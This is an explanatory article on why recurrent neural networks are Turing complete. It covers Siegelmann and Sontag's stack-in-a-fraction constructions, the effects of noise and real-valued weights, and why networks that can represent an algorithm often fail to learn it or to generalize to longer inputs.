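# Turing completeness of recurrent neural networks and the 2013 to 2016 belief that they could learn arbitrary programs

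## Recurrent networks, Turing machines and three separate questions

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, and computer scientists use it as the standard definition of what an algorithm can do. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an RNN with suitable weights can simulate any Turing machine. This property, called Turing completeness, assumes unlimited memory and time.

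Between 2013 and 2016, several leading researchers took the proof that recurrent networks are Turing complete as a reason to expect that training could make them learn general programs from examples. They built the Neural Turing Machine and a series of successors for this purpose. Those systems learned some short algorithms and failed, sometimes oddly, on others. The proof showed only that good weights exist, and the experiments ended up testing how well training could find them.

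### The recurrent update

At each step a simple recurrent network computes

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input item at step t, written as a vector, and h(t) is the state, a list of n numbers that holds what the network has kept from earlier items. W is an n-by-n matrix that sets how strongly each entry of the old state affects each entry of the new one. U does the same for the input, and b is a vector of constants. The function f acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output at each step is usually a weighted sum of the entries of the state.

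The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so a small set of weights can process an input of any length. A feedforward network, which passes its input through a stack of layers once and keeps no state, has a fixed number of input slots. *Learning Numeracy* (2019), a paper on binary arithmetic, notes that earlier feedforward adders trained on n-bit numbers could operate on no more than n bits.

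Binary addition makes a good running example. Suppose the network receives two numbers one column at a time, starting from the right. Let s be the sum of the two bits in the column and the carry from the column before. The new carry is 1 if s is 2 or 3, and the digit to write is s minus twice the new carry. Three ReLU units are enough:

h1 = ReLU(s − 1), h2 = ReLU(s − 2), h3 = ReLU(s)

The new carry is h1 − h2, and the digit is h3 − 2(h1 − h2). In the notation of the update, every row of W is (1, −1, 0), every row of U is (1, 1), and b is (−1, −2, 0). Adding 3 (011) and 6 (110) goes like this:

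| Column, from the right | Bits | Carry in | s | State (h1, h2, h3) | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The digits, read from the last column to the first, are 1001, which is 9. The first carry is zero, and if the carry into a column is correct, so are that column's digit and the carry out of it. By induction, the network adds numbers of any length.

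### Training through the unrolled steps

In practice, people train the weights instead of choosing them this way. Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers, and it treats the recurrent network as a deep feedforward one. Each step gets its own copy of the update, so a network that reads a sequence of T items becomes a feedforward network T layers deep, in which every layer shares the same W, U and b. The total error E (for example, the squared difference between the network's digits and the right ones, summed over all columns) is then a function of the weights, and calculus gives its slope with respect to each of them.

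A state h(t) affects the error through the output at its own step and through the next state h(t+1), so the algorithm, called backpropagation through time, starts at the last step and works back to the first, adding up each step's contribution to the slope ∂E/∂W. Gradient descent then replaces W by W − η ∂E/∂W, where η is a small positive number, and updates U and b in the same way. Training repeats this whole process many thousands of times.

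Training by gradient descent has three built-in limits. First, each backward step multiplies the error signal by W and by the slope of f, and over a long sequence the product tends to vanish or explode. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, reduces this problem. Second, f needs a usable slope. A unit that rounds down to a whole number is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Third, E covers only the steps in the training examples. If every training number has 20 bits, E contains no term for a carry that travels 50 columns.

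### Turing machines and the weaker machines below them

A Turing machine has a control unit, which is always in one of finitely many states, and a head that sits over one cell of the tape. Each rule specifies, for a given state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. Machines with less memory are weaker. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) describes them by the formal languages, or sets of strings, that each can recognize.

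A finite automaton has states but no tape. It can recognize strings with an even number of 1s using two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but it cannot recognize aⁿbⁿ, the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with k states must land in the same state after two different counts of a's between 0 and k. From then on it behaves the same way in both cases, so if it accepts the matching number of b's after one count, it also wrongly accepts that number after the other.

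A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a pile of symbols that it can access only at the top. To recognize aⁿbⁿ, it pushes each a onto the stack, removes one for each b, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. It cannot recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because matching the b's uses up the record of the a's and leaves nothing to compare the c's with. A Turing machine can recognize this language by sweeping along the tape repeatedly, crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass. Counter machines do not fit neatly into this hierarchy. Merrill points out that a machine with two counters can also recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but no number of counters will let it check nested brackets of two kinds, which is easy with a stack.

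Adding two numbers column by column is at the lowest level of the hierarchy, because a finite automaton that also writes output can do it by remembering only the carry. If the sum is instead written as text, such as "101+1=", the machine has to store the whole first number before it reads the second, and no fixed number of states is enough for every length.

### Three questions about addition

Expressivity is whether weights exist that add numbers of any length, and the three-unit network shows that they do. Learnability is whether training on examples finds such weights. Length generalization is whether a network that adds 20-bit numbers correctly also adds 2,000-bit ones correctly.

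Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of the gap between what a recurrent network can compute and what it learns in training, in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the better ones, and scored each network on its size as well as its errors. For binary addition, the search used the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20 and found a small network that adds the two current digits to the previous carry, then halves the sum and rounds down to get the next carry. They proved that this network is correct for all pairs of integers. They also trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks by gradient descent, three times each. The best reached 79.4% accuracy on larger numbers, even though they chose it by its test score, which favors a high result.

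The comparison isn't quite fair, since the standard networks had no unit that rounds down. But they didn't need one to represent the adder, which is a finite automaton with outputs. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites proofs that ordinary RNNs and LSTMs can emulate any such automaton. The 79.4% also doesn't show that gradient descent can't learn to add. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM to add two 9-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, though they had to devise a new curriculum because the usual one, with easy examples first, did not work. *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (Joulin and Mikolov, 2015) reports that some runs of the network carried binary addition over to longer numbers while others overfitted. The runs differed only in their random initialization, so expressivity can't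 explain the difference.

Training goes wrong partly because finite data rarely determine the intended rule. In the simplest case, which Merrill describes, a finite automaton can fit any finite sample of strings perfectly by storing each string with its label in a tree, but it is useless on new strings. An alternative is to look for the smallest automaton that fits the sample, but this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

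Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand that is correct on aⁿbⁿ for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations on strings with n up to 21. The best of these is correct up to n = 72 and then starts to accept strings with one b too few, though its training error is almost identical to that of the perfect network. Another trained network had a slightly lower training error than the perfect one but did even worse on the test than the best trained network. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started gradient descent at perfect weights for three small languages, and training moved the weights away from those values. The effect was small (on matched brackets the excess over the best possible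 error rose from 0.8% to between 1% and 5%), but it suggests that with finite data, gradient descent may not stay at the correct program even when it starts there.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs, even if it gets endless examples and only has to settle on the right answer eventually. A Turing-complete network can represent all of those functions, so Turing completeness, if anything, makes learning harder, because more wrong programs fit the same examples. Gold's theorem doesn't rule out learning a narrower class of functions, but showing that a class can be learned takes a separate proof. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) gives one that covers binary addition, for two-layer feedforward networks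 of infinite width that execute the algorithm one instruction at a time.

### From 20 bits to 2,000

Even if training produces a network that adds all 20-bit numbers correctly, it may fail on longer ones. Suppose the three-unit adder had 0.99 and −0.99 in W instead of 1 and −1, and each output were rounded to the nearest digit. A carry would then lose one percent of its size at every column it crossed. The network would still add every pair of 20-bit numbers correctly, because a carry would be worth about 0.82 after 20 columns. After 69 columns, it would fall below one half and the digit would be wrong. Tests on random 2,000-bit numbers would almost certainly miss this, since fewer than one pair in 10¹⁷ contains a carry that long. The trained LSTM that failed at n = 73 had much the same defect, because its internal counter gradually lost value.

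Measured results vary widely between architectures. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained several networks on numbers of up to 20 bits. On addition, an LSTM with attention worked up to length 25 and a recurrent network with stacks worked up to 100, while their Neural GPU stayed correct to about 2,000 bits, even on multiplication. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) describes a small gated recurrent network that learned from 3-digit sums, was nearly perfect at 6 digits and remained accurate at 10. The paper attributes this partly to sharing weights over time and partly to how the problem was presented. Shared weights evidently help, but they guarantee only that the network applies the same rule at every step, not that the rule is correct.

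Papazov and colleagues got much further by changing the training data. Their controllers read and write one cell of an unbounded grid at a time and learn from step-by-step records of an expert's actions. After training on 25 such records, with binary numbers of at most 3 digits, an ordinary RNN and a gated one both added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. The records alone do not guarantee this result, because a controller can match the expert on every sum of up to 3 digits and still stop too early on longer ones. Papazov and colleagues constructed such a controller with 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct one. Other models in the study were large enough to represent that incorrect rule, yet five of six training configurations still reached the 5,000-digit limit. This is somewhat at odds with the drift that Abudy and colleagues found. Perhaps a record of every action leaves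 less to guess than a sample of strings does, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

Testing also cannot establish, in general, that a network works on inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and return a length L such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on every input. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, decline to claim that their networks work at arbitrary length, since they tested only up to a maximum length. Establishing that a particular network does so requires a proof about that network, like the induction for the three-unit adder.

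### The universal approximation theorem

Feedforward networks also have a famous existence theorem, and people read too much into it in the same way. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that a network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Turing completeness instead concerns exact computation on inputs of any length, with a fixed number of units. Both results establish that suitable weights exist without describing a way to find them.

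The 1989 paper leaves open how many units a given accuracy requires. One of its theorems shows that a hidden layer with n units can exactly reproduce any table with n entries. The table for adding 20-bit numbers has 2⁴⁰ entries, so that construction would use about a trillion units, while a recurrent network can do the same addition with three. Far smaller feedforward adders exist, but the theorem doesn't provide them. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Jeremy Bernstein proved a version of the theorem in which the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He presented it as one part of a three-part puzzle: whether a suitable network exists, whether one can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data.

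Hornik and his co-authors drew the bolder conclusion that, since suitable networks exist, any lack of success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine. This is logically sound, but "inadequate learning" has to cover nearly everything that goes wrong in practice. Two years later, Hornik (1991) wrote in the abstract of a follow-up paper that continuous mappings "can be learned" by such networks, although he had again proved only that the weights exist.

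## 1943 to 1998: the proofs that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines

### Threshold networks and Pollack's conjecture

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealized neurons. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A neuron with two inputs, each with weight 1, is an AND gate if its threshold is 2 and an OR gate if its threshold is 1. A negative weight gives a NOT gate. A single neuron can also compute the carry in binary addition if its threshold is 2 and its inputs, each with weight 1, are the two current bits and its own previous output.

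Logic gates are enough to build any finite automaton, so threshold networks can simulate every finite automaton, but nothing more powerful. A network of twenty threshold units, for example, has 2²⁰ possible combinations of outputs, so it is itself a finite automaton with about a million states. Siegelmann (1996), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata*, proved that networks with almost any activation function can also simulate every finite automaton, as long as the function approaches one value for large negative inputs and a different one for large positive inputs.

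To match a Turing machine's unbounded memory, a network needs either more units as the computation goes on or units that can take infinitely many values. Several researchers in the 1980s added units. Jordan Pollack used units with infinitely many values in his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, which proposed a Turing-complete network with a fixed number of units that he called a "neuring machine". His units multiplied their inputs together as well as adding them. Multiplication is a natural way to build a conditional, because multiplying a value q by a control signal c gives q when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0.

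Pollack conjectured but did not prove that a network needed these products. According to Siegelmann's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), researchers accepted the conjecture fairly widely for a time and cited it as a reason to build networks with multiplicative connections.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, refuted the conjecture in a four-page paper. Their network uses the ordinary recurrent update, with weighted sums and no products. For the function f they chose the saturated-linear function:

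σ(x) = 0 if x < 0, x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 if x > 1

This equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so the result carries over to ReLU networks at the cost of some extra units.

A year later, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved a stronger version. For every function on binary strings that a Turing machine can compute, some recurrent network with finitely many units and rational weights computes it too. All units start at zero. The input arrives one bit at a time on one line, while a second line carries a 1 for as long as the input lasts. Both lines then stay at 0 while the network keeps updating. If the Turing machine halts, the network eventually outputs the answer bit by bit, and a second output line marks when the answer is present. If the machine never halts, that line stays at 0 forever. Conversely, a Turing machine can carry out the network's arithmetic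 on fractions, so the two models have the same power.

The theorem assumes that each unit stores its value exactly, as a fraction with as many digits as the computation requires. It also assumes that the network can run for any number of steps after the input ends, so it does not apply to a network that must produce its output as soon as it reads the last symbol. The number of units is fixed, so the whole unbounded tape has to be stored in the digits of a few numbers.

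### A tape stored in two numbers

The first step is to split the tape at the head into two stacks. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the right stack holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol and move right, the machine pops the right stack and pushes the new symbol onto the left one. To move left, it shifts the top symbol of the left stack onto the right one. A finite control with two stacks can therefore do anything a Turing machine can.

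Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack as one number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point, the next symbol is the second digit, and so on. Bit 0 becomes the digit 1 and bit 1 becomes the digit 3. If the bits from the top down are b₁, b₂, ..., bₖ, then

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + ... + (2bₖ + 1)/4ᵏ

and an empty stack is 0. Every stack operation is now a weighted sum, with σ around it where the answer has to be a bit:

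| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push bit b | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 |
| Pop, where b is the top bit | 4q − 2b − 1 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) |
| Test for emptiness (0 if empty, 1 if not) | σ(4q) |

Pushing divides q by 4, which moves every digit one place to the right, and then puts the new digit in front. Popping subtracts the front digit and moves the rest back. For example, the stack 1, 0 (with 1 on top) is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read it, the network computes 4 · 13/16 − 2 = 5/4, which σ cuts down to 1. Popping gives 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, the code for a stack that holds a single 0. A few more operations go like this:

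| Operation | Stack, top first | q | σ(4q − 2) | σ(4q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 13/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Pop | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pop | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Push 0 | 0, 1 | 7/16 | 0 | 1 |

Plain binary would store the same bits in half the space, but a network with fixed weights couldn't always read the top one. A stack with a 0 on top and nine 1s below it would be 0.0111111111, or 511/1024, while a stack with a single 1 would be 512/1024. A continuous function has to be very steep to output 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Deeper stacks bring the two values closer still, so no fixed weight is large enough for all of them. An empty stack and a stack of 0s would also have the same code.

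In the base-4 code, every stack with a 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. No value falls between 1/2 and 3/4, however deep the stack, so σ can rise from 0 to 1 across that gap with a slope of only 4. The same gap appears below each digit, so it is still there after every pop. Other codes also work if they leave such a gap. In the lecture slides *Turing Machines and RNNs*, Yang uses base 3 with a separate number for each tape symbol and calls the gap a "margin".

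The encoding needs more precision as it stores more symbols. Each symbol takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 symbols.

### A switch that does not multiply

Pollack's products were there to make an operation conditional, and the proof needs something to replace them. Suppose the network should pop a stack when a control signal c is 1 and leave the stack alone when c is 0. Siegelmann and Sontag use this update, where b is again the top bit:

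q(t+1) = σ( σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

When c is 1, the first inner term is σ(4q − 2b − 1), which is the popped stack, and the second is σ(q − 1), which is 0 because q is never above 1. When c is 0, the first term is σ(4q − 2b − 4), which is 0 because 4q − 2b − 4 is negative, and the second is q. With q = 13/16 and b = 1, the update gives the popped stack, 1/4, for c = 1 and the unchanged stack, 13/16, for c = 0.

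Pushing the unwanted term to zero or below removes it, because σ outputs 0 there. In general, if c is a bit and q lies between 0 and 1, then c·q = σ(q + c − 1). This can fail when c is not a bit (for c = q = 1/2 it gives 0 instead of 1/4), but simulating a stack machine never requires multiplying two stack values.

The finite control has one unit per control state. At each step, the unit for the current state is 1 and the others are 0. The product of k bits equals σ(their sum − k + 1), so one unit can detect any particular combination of control state and stack readings. Each stack can be empty, have a 0 on top or have a 1 on top, so two stacks have nine possible combinations and each control state needs nine detectors.

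One step of the simulated machine takes four updates of the network. The first reads the two stacks, and the second determines which detector should be on. The third computes four candidate values for each stack (unchanged, with a 0 pushed, with a 1 pushed, and popped), and the detectors force all but one to zero. The fourth adds the candidates for each stack. A small counter allows the halting signal only on every fourth update. Five more units push the incoming bits onto the first stack, and eleven units read out the answer at the end and can reset the network.

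### From 100,000 units to 886

A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is included in its input, so a network that simulates a universal machine can run any program with one fixed set of weights. Siegelmann and Sontag constructed successively smaller networks of this kind.

The 1991 network used three unary stacks, which are counters. It stored a count s as q = 1 − 2⁻ˢ, added one by computing q/2 + 1/2, and subtracted one by computing 2q − 1. This encoding is simpler than the base-4 code but exponentially slower, because a tape with n bits can represent a number as large as 2ⁿ, and the network has to count up to it one by one. Siegelmann and Sontag added a note about this slowdown to an online copy of the 1991 paper.

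Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 network has 12s + 50 units, where s is the number of control states. They estimated that a universal two-stack machine needs 84 states, based on Marvin Minsky's universal machine with seven states and four tape symbols and Claude Shannon's method for reducing the number of symbols by adding states. That gives 1,058 units, of which 765 are detectors. They called the estimate very conservative.

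| Version | Memory | Units in the universal network | Time to simulate T machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Three unary stacks | Under 100,000 | Exponential in T |
| 1992 | Two base-4 stacks | 1,058 | 4T, plus time proportional to the input length |
| 1993 and 1995 | Two base-4 stacks | 886 | 2T, plus time proportional to the input length |

The last row needs care because the real-time simulation and the 886-unit universal network are different networks in Siegelmann's thesis. Siegelmann and Sontag list both results in the abstract of their 1995 journal article, where real time means one network update per machine step. In the thesis, the 886-unit network has two levels and needs two updates per machine step. Siegelmann then folds the two levels into one to reach real time, which takes many more detectors. Her formula allows for up to about 52,500 units with the same universal machine,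 though she remarks that not all of them are needed.

### Weights written by hand

Nobody trained any of these networks. Siegelmann and Sontag translate the rule table of a Turing machine into weights, much as a compiler translates a program into machine code. In her thesis, Siegelmann designed a small programming language, NEL, with variables, loops and subroutines, and showed how to compile any NEL program into a recurrent network. Her proof of the linear-time simulation is mostly a short NEL program that runs a machine with two stacks. The compiled weights are fractions with numerators between −4 and 8 and denominators up to 4, and the long numbers are all in the network's state.

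Siegelmann and Sontag knew that learning was a separate matter from computational power. In their 1991 paper they ask whether a network can in principle solve every problem that a digital computer can, "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation". In the 1992 paper they cite Sontag's earlier result that a feedforward network with only two units and a suitably chosen activation function can fit any set of examples. They conclude that such a network cannot generalize from examples, though the activation function in that result is artificial.

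The construction also shows why training might have trouble finding these weights. Suppose gradient descent learned the pop operation as 3.99q − 2b − 1 instead of 4q − 2b − 1. Take a deep stack that holds only 1s, so that q is almost exactly 1. Successive pops give about 0.99, 0.95, 0.79 and 0.16, so the network then reads a 0 on top of a stack that should still contain only 1s. Each pop multiplies any existing error by about four, so a 0.25% error in one weight corrupts the stack within four pops.

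A network could perhaps learn a more robust way to store a stack, at least up to a certain depth, but the particular weights in the proof seem hard to learn.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

If a network can simulate any Turing machine, questions about networks can be as hard as questions about programs. Siegelmann and Sontag show that no algorithm can decide, for every network with rational weights, whether a given unit will ever take the value 0, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide in general whether a network without inputs, started from a given state, will ever settle to a fixed state. This second result is relevant to a use of recurrent networks that John Hopfield had made popular in the 1980s, in which the network starts from a pattern and retrieves a stored memory by settling to a fixed state.

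Whether the question about a single unit is decidable depends on the activation function. With threshold units it is decidable, because the network has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one. With purely linear units it also appears to be decidable, though that rests on a widely believed conjecture. The saturated-linear function is linear in the middle and acts as a threshold at the ends, and Siegelmann and Sontag found it remarkable that this combination makes the question undecidable when neither part does so alone.

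### The standard sigmoid

Few people trained networks with the saturated-linear function. In the early 1990s, researchers usually used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and the stack construction does not work with it. A saturated-linear unit can output exactly 0 or 1, but a sigmoid unit only comes close, and how close depends on its inputs. For example, a sigmoid AND gate gives a slightly different "false" for the inputs (0, 0) than for (0, 1). These differences add errors to the stored numbers at every step and eventually corrupt them.

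Kilian and Siegelmann (1993), in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks*, got around this with what they called an alarm clock machine. It has a fixed number of clocks, each ringing at regular intervals, and it stores data in the differences between their ringing times. When a clock rings, the control acts for a few steps and may delay a clock by one step or lengthen its period by one. It then rests until the next ring. While it rests, the control units move back toward their fixed points exponentially fast, so the total error they send into the other units stays small and bounded.

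Kilian and Siegelmann use counters to build the clocks, storing a count of v as roughly B⁻ᵛ, where B is a constant greater than 2. Counting up divides the stored number by B, and counting down multiplies it by B. They show that the stored values stay within one percent of their correct values in every clock cycle. The construction works for a broad class of S-shaped functions, and they suggest that Turing completeness may be a fairly common property of recurrent networks.

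A computation of T steps can take the network a number of steps exponential in T. The network must also store extremely small numbers. A counter that has reached 1,000 holds a value below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and any disturbance larger than that erases it. Kilian and Siegelmann describe the construction as "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding, and point out that nobody can fix in advance how many bits of precision it will need.

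### Real-valued weights and the "super-Turing" claim

All the results so far use rational weights. Siegelmann and Sontag, in *Analog computation Via Neural Networks*, asked what happens if the weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Siegelmann's thesis sets out the whole picture, in terms of the languages that each kind of network can recognize:

| Weights | With no time limit | In time polynomial in the input length |
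|---|---|---|
| Integer | Regular languages (those of finite automata) | Regular languages |
| Rational | Every language that a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Real | Every language | P/poly |

P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is the class it can solve in polynomial time if it also gets advice of polynomial length for each input length. The advice has to be the same for all inputs of that length, but it doesn't have to be computable, so P/poly contains some problems that no ordinary computer can solve. The bottom row is the basis for calling such networks "super-Turing". Siegelmann and Sontag list the term among the keywords of the journal version, *Analog computation via neural networks* (1994).

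The proof stores the answers in a weight, in the form of logic circuits. For each input length n, some circuit gives the right answer for all inputs of that length. Siegelmann and Sontag write the circuits for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on as one endless string of digits and use it as a single weight. The string is in base 9 and has only even digits, which leaves gaps like those in the stack code. Given an input of length n, a network of about 1,000 units reads through the digits to the n-th circuit and runs it. Every language has such circuits, but for most languages they grow exponentially with n, so the network needs exponential time in general. One irrational weight is enough, and the rest can be rational.

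Even with real weights, these networks probably cannot solve all NP-hard problems in polynomial time. If they could, much of the standard hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

The main objection is that all of the extra power comes from the weight. In a simpler case, suppose the n-th digit of a weight is 1 if the n-th computer program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this weight can "solve" the halting problem by looking up a digit, but nobody could build it without already having the answers. The logician Martin Davis later made this criticism of super-Turing claims in general, arguing that if you put something uncomputable into a machine, it is no surprise to get something uncomputable out. Yang calls the real-weight theorem "purely theoretical".

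Siegelmann and Sontag reply, in effect, that nature may contain such numbers. The motion of a weight on a spring, for example, depends on stiffness and friction, which are real constants that nobody can measure exactly or perhaps even compute. They concede that rational constants would produce the same qualitative behavior over any finite time, and that only the long-run behavior depends on the true values. This seems to give up most of the practical claim, since every experiment lasts a finite time. In her thesis, Siegelmann also acknowledges that the infinite precision may make the work irrelevant to how brains produce thought, because neurons are often considered imprecise.

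### Noise

Siegelmann and Sontag did claim that their networks were somewhat robust, in that small enough changes to the weights, the activation function or the updates would not affect a computation over a finite time. But the longer the computation runs, the smaller those changes have to be. In the stack code, the fourth symbol from the top changes q by only 2/256, so noise of one part in a hundred can hide it. The claim therefore leaves open how much of a Turing machine's power a network keeps when there is noise of a fixed size at every step.

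Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a recurrent network that performs a finite automaton's computation must have states organized like those of the smallest automaton that performs it. He stated as a corollary that a network with noise in its state can perform only finite-state computations, because each state of the simulated machine needs its own region of the network's state space, wide enough to absorb the noise, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many such regions.

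Casey's corollary was true, but his proof of it contained an error. He had argued that a bounded, closed space can contain only finitely many separate regions that each have some width. Maass and Orponen gave a counterexample in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Infinitely many non-overlapping intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The argument holds only if every region has at least some fixed minimum width. Casey (1998) acknowledged the error and corrected the proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

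Maass and Orponen had meanwhile proved a much more general theorem. Casey assumed that the noise has a maximum size and that the network always answers correctly. Under Gaussian noise, for example, a network cannot always answer correctly, because any state can turn into any other with some small probability. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the answer be right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. They also assumed that the noise spreads each state out smoothly, which held in every concrete case they had examined. Under these conditions the network can recognize only regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognize. This holds for arbitrarily small noise, unlimited computation time and arbitrary real weights, so such noise removes the network's super-Turing power as well as its ability to simulate Turing machines.

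The proof uses the probability distribution over the network's states after the network has read part of its input. Smooth noise blurs these distributions, and only finitely many blurred distributions differ enough from one another to lead to different answers. Each group of similar distributions can then serve as one state of a finite automaton. Maass and Orponen also proved a partial converse. For every regular language, some recurrent network recognizes it without error as long as the noise stays below a certain size. This works because saturating units pull a slightly wrong value back to 0 or 1 at every step, whereas a number that stores a stack has no such correct value to return to.

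These theorems don't apply directly to a network on a digital computer, which rounds its numbers in a repeatable way instead of adding random noise. But rounding to a fixed number of bits still leaves the network with finitely many states. Every real computer also has finite memory. In her thesis, Siegelmann defends the Turing machine as a model by pointing out that a program that copies a string will work on longer strings if someone adds another disk, so it makes sense to study what the program could do with unlimited storage. A recurrent network of fixed size can only get more memory by using more digits in every number, and noise makes those extra digits useless.

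Gaussian noise limits what a recurrent network can compute even further. Maass and Sontag showed in the late 1990s that a network with this kind of noise on every unit can't recognize all the regular languages. For example, it can't reliably tell whether arbitrarily long strings began with a 0, because the noise at each step further obscures the network's record of the first symbol.

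## 1989 to 2012: the first attempts to train networks to compute

While Siegelmann and Sontag were translating Turing machines into weights, other researchers were trying to train recurrent networks on small formal languages. They gave a network strings labeled "legal" or "illegal", adjusted the weights by gradient descent, and tested it on longer strings. About twenty years before the Neural Turing Machine, some of them wrote that a network that could represent a language often failed to learn it.

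### Finite automata from examples

In *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989) trained a network to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which requires a four-state automaton. They started with 30 strings of up to four symbols and added about 30 longer ones that the network got wrong. The network then classified every string of up to 20 symbols correctly.

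Their network multiplied state units by input units, as Pollack's had:

Sᵢ(t+1) = g( Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t) )

Here S is the state, I is the input symbol, g is the sigmoid, and the sum runs over j and k. Each weight resembles the automaton rule "in state j, on symbol k, go to state i." Turing completeness doesn't require these products, but they seemed to help training. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues mention preliminary results in which networks without these products took longer to train and were less likely to succeed.

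That second paper, from 1991, mainly describes a harder test. A program generated a random automaton with ten states, and the researchers didn't look at it. They trained four networks on its first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, and three of the four learned the whole training set. When tested on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, the trained networks made errors, usually on less than 1% of the strings.

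Giles and his colleagues then extracted an automaton from each network. They divided the range of every state unit into equal parts (for example, below and above 0.5), treated each combination of parts as one state, and recorded which state followed which on each symbol. A standard algorithm merged the redundant states. Different divisions gave different automata, so they picked the small one that turned up most often. It was identical to the hidden automaton, so it makes no errors on strings of any length. The networks do make mistakes, because small numerical errors can build up over a long string, which the automaton prevents by rounding at every step.

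The rounding works because it assumes that the answer is a finite automaton, which the training had not established. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model with ReLU units, whether an extracted automaton matches the network. Their proof builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's construction.

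### A stack for gradient descent

To recognize languages such as aⁿbⁿ, a network needs memory that grows with the input. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (1993), Sun, Giles and colleagues considered storing a stack in the digits of a fraction, as Pollack and Siegelmann had done, but rejected this method for training. Although the fraction is continuous, a tiny change to it can turn one stack into another. Sun and his co-authors wrote that without additional knowledge it is "almost impossible to train an infinite neural system" to do what one wants.

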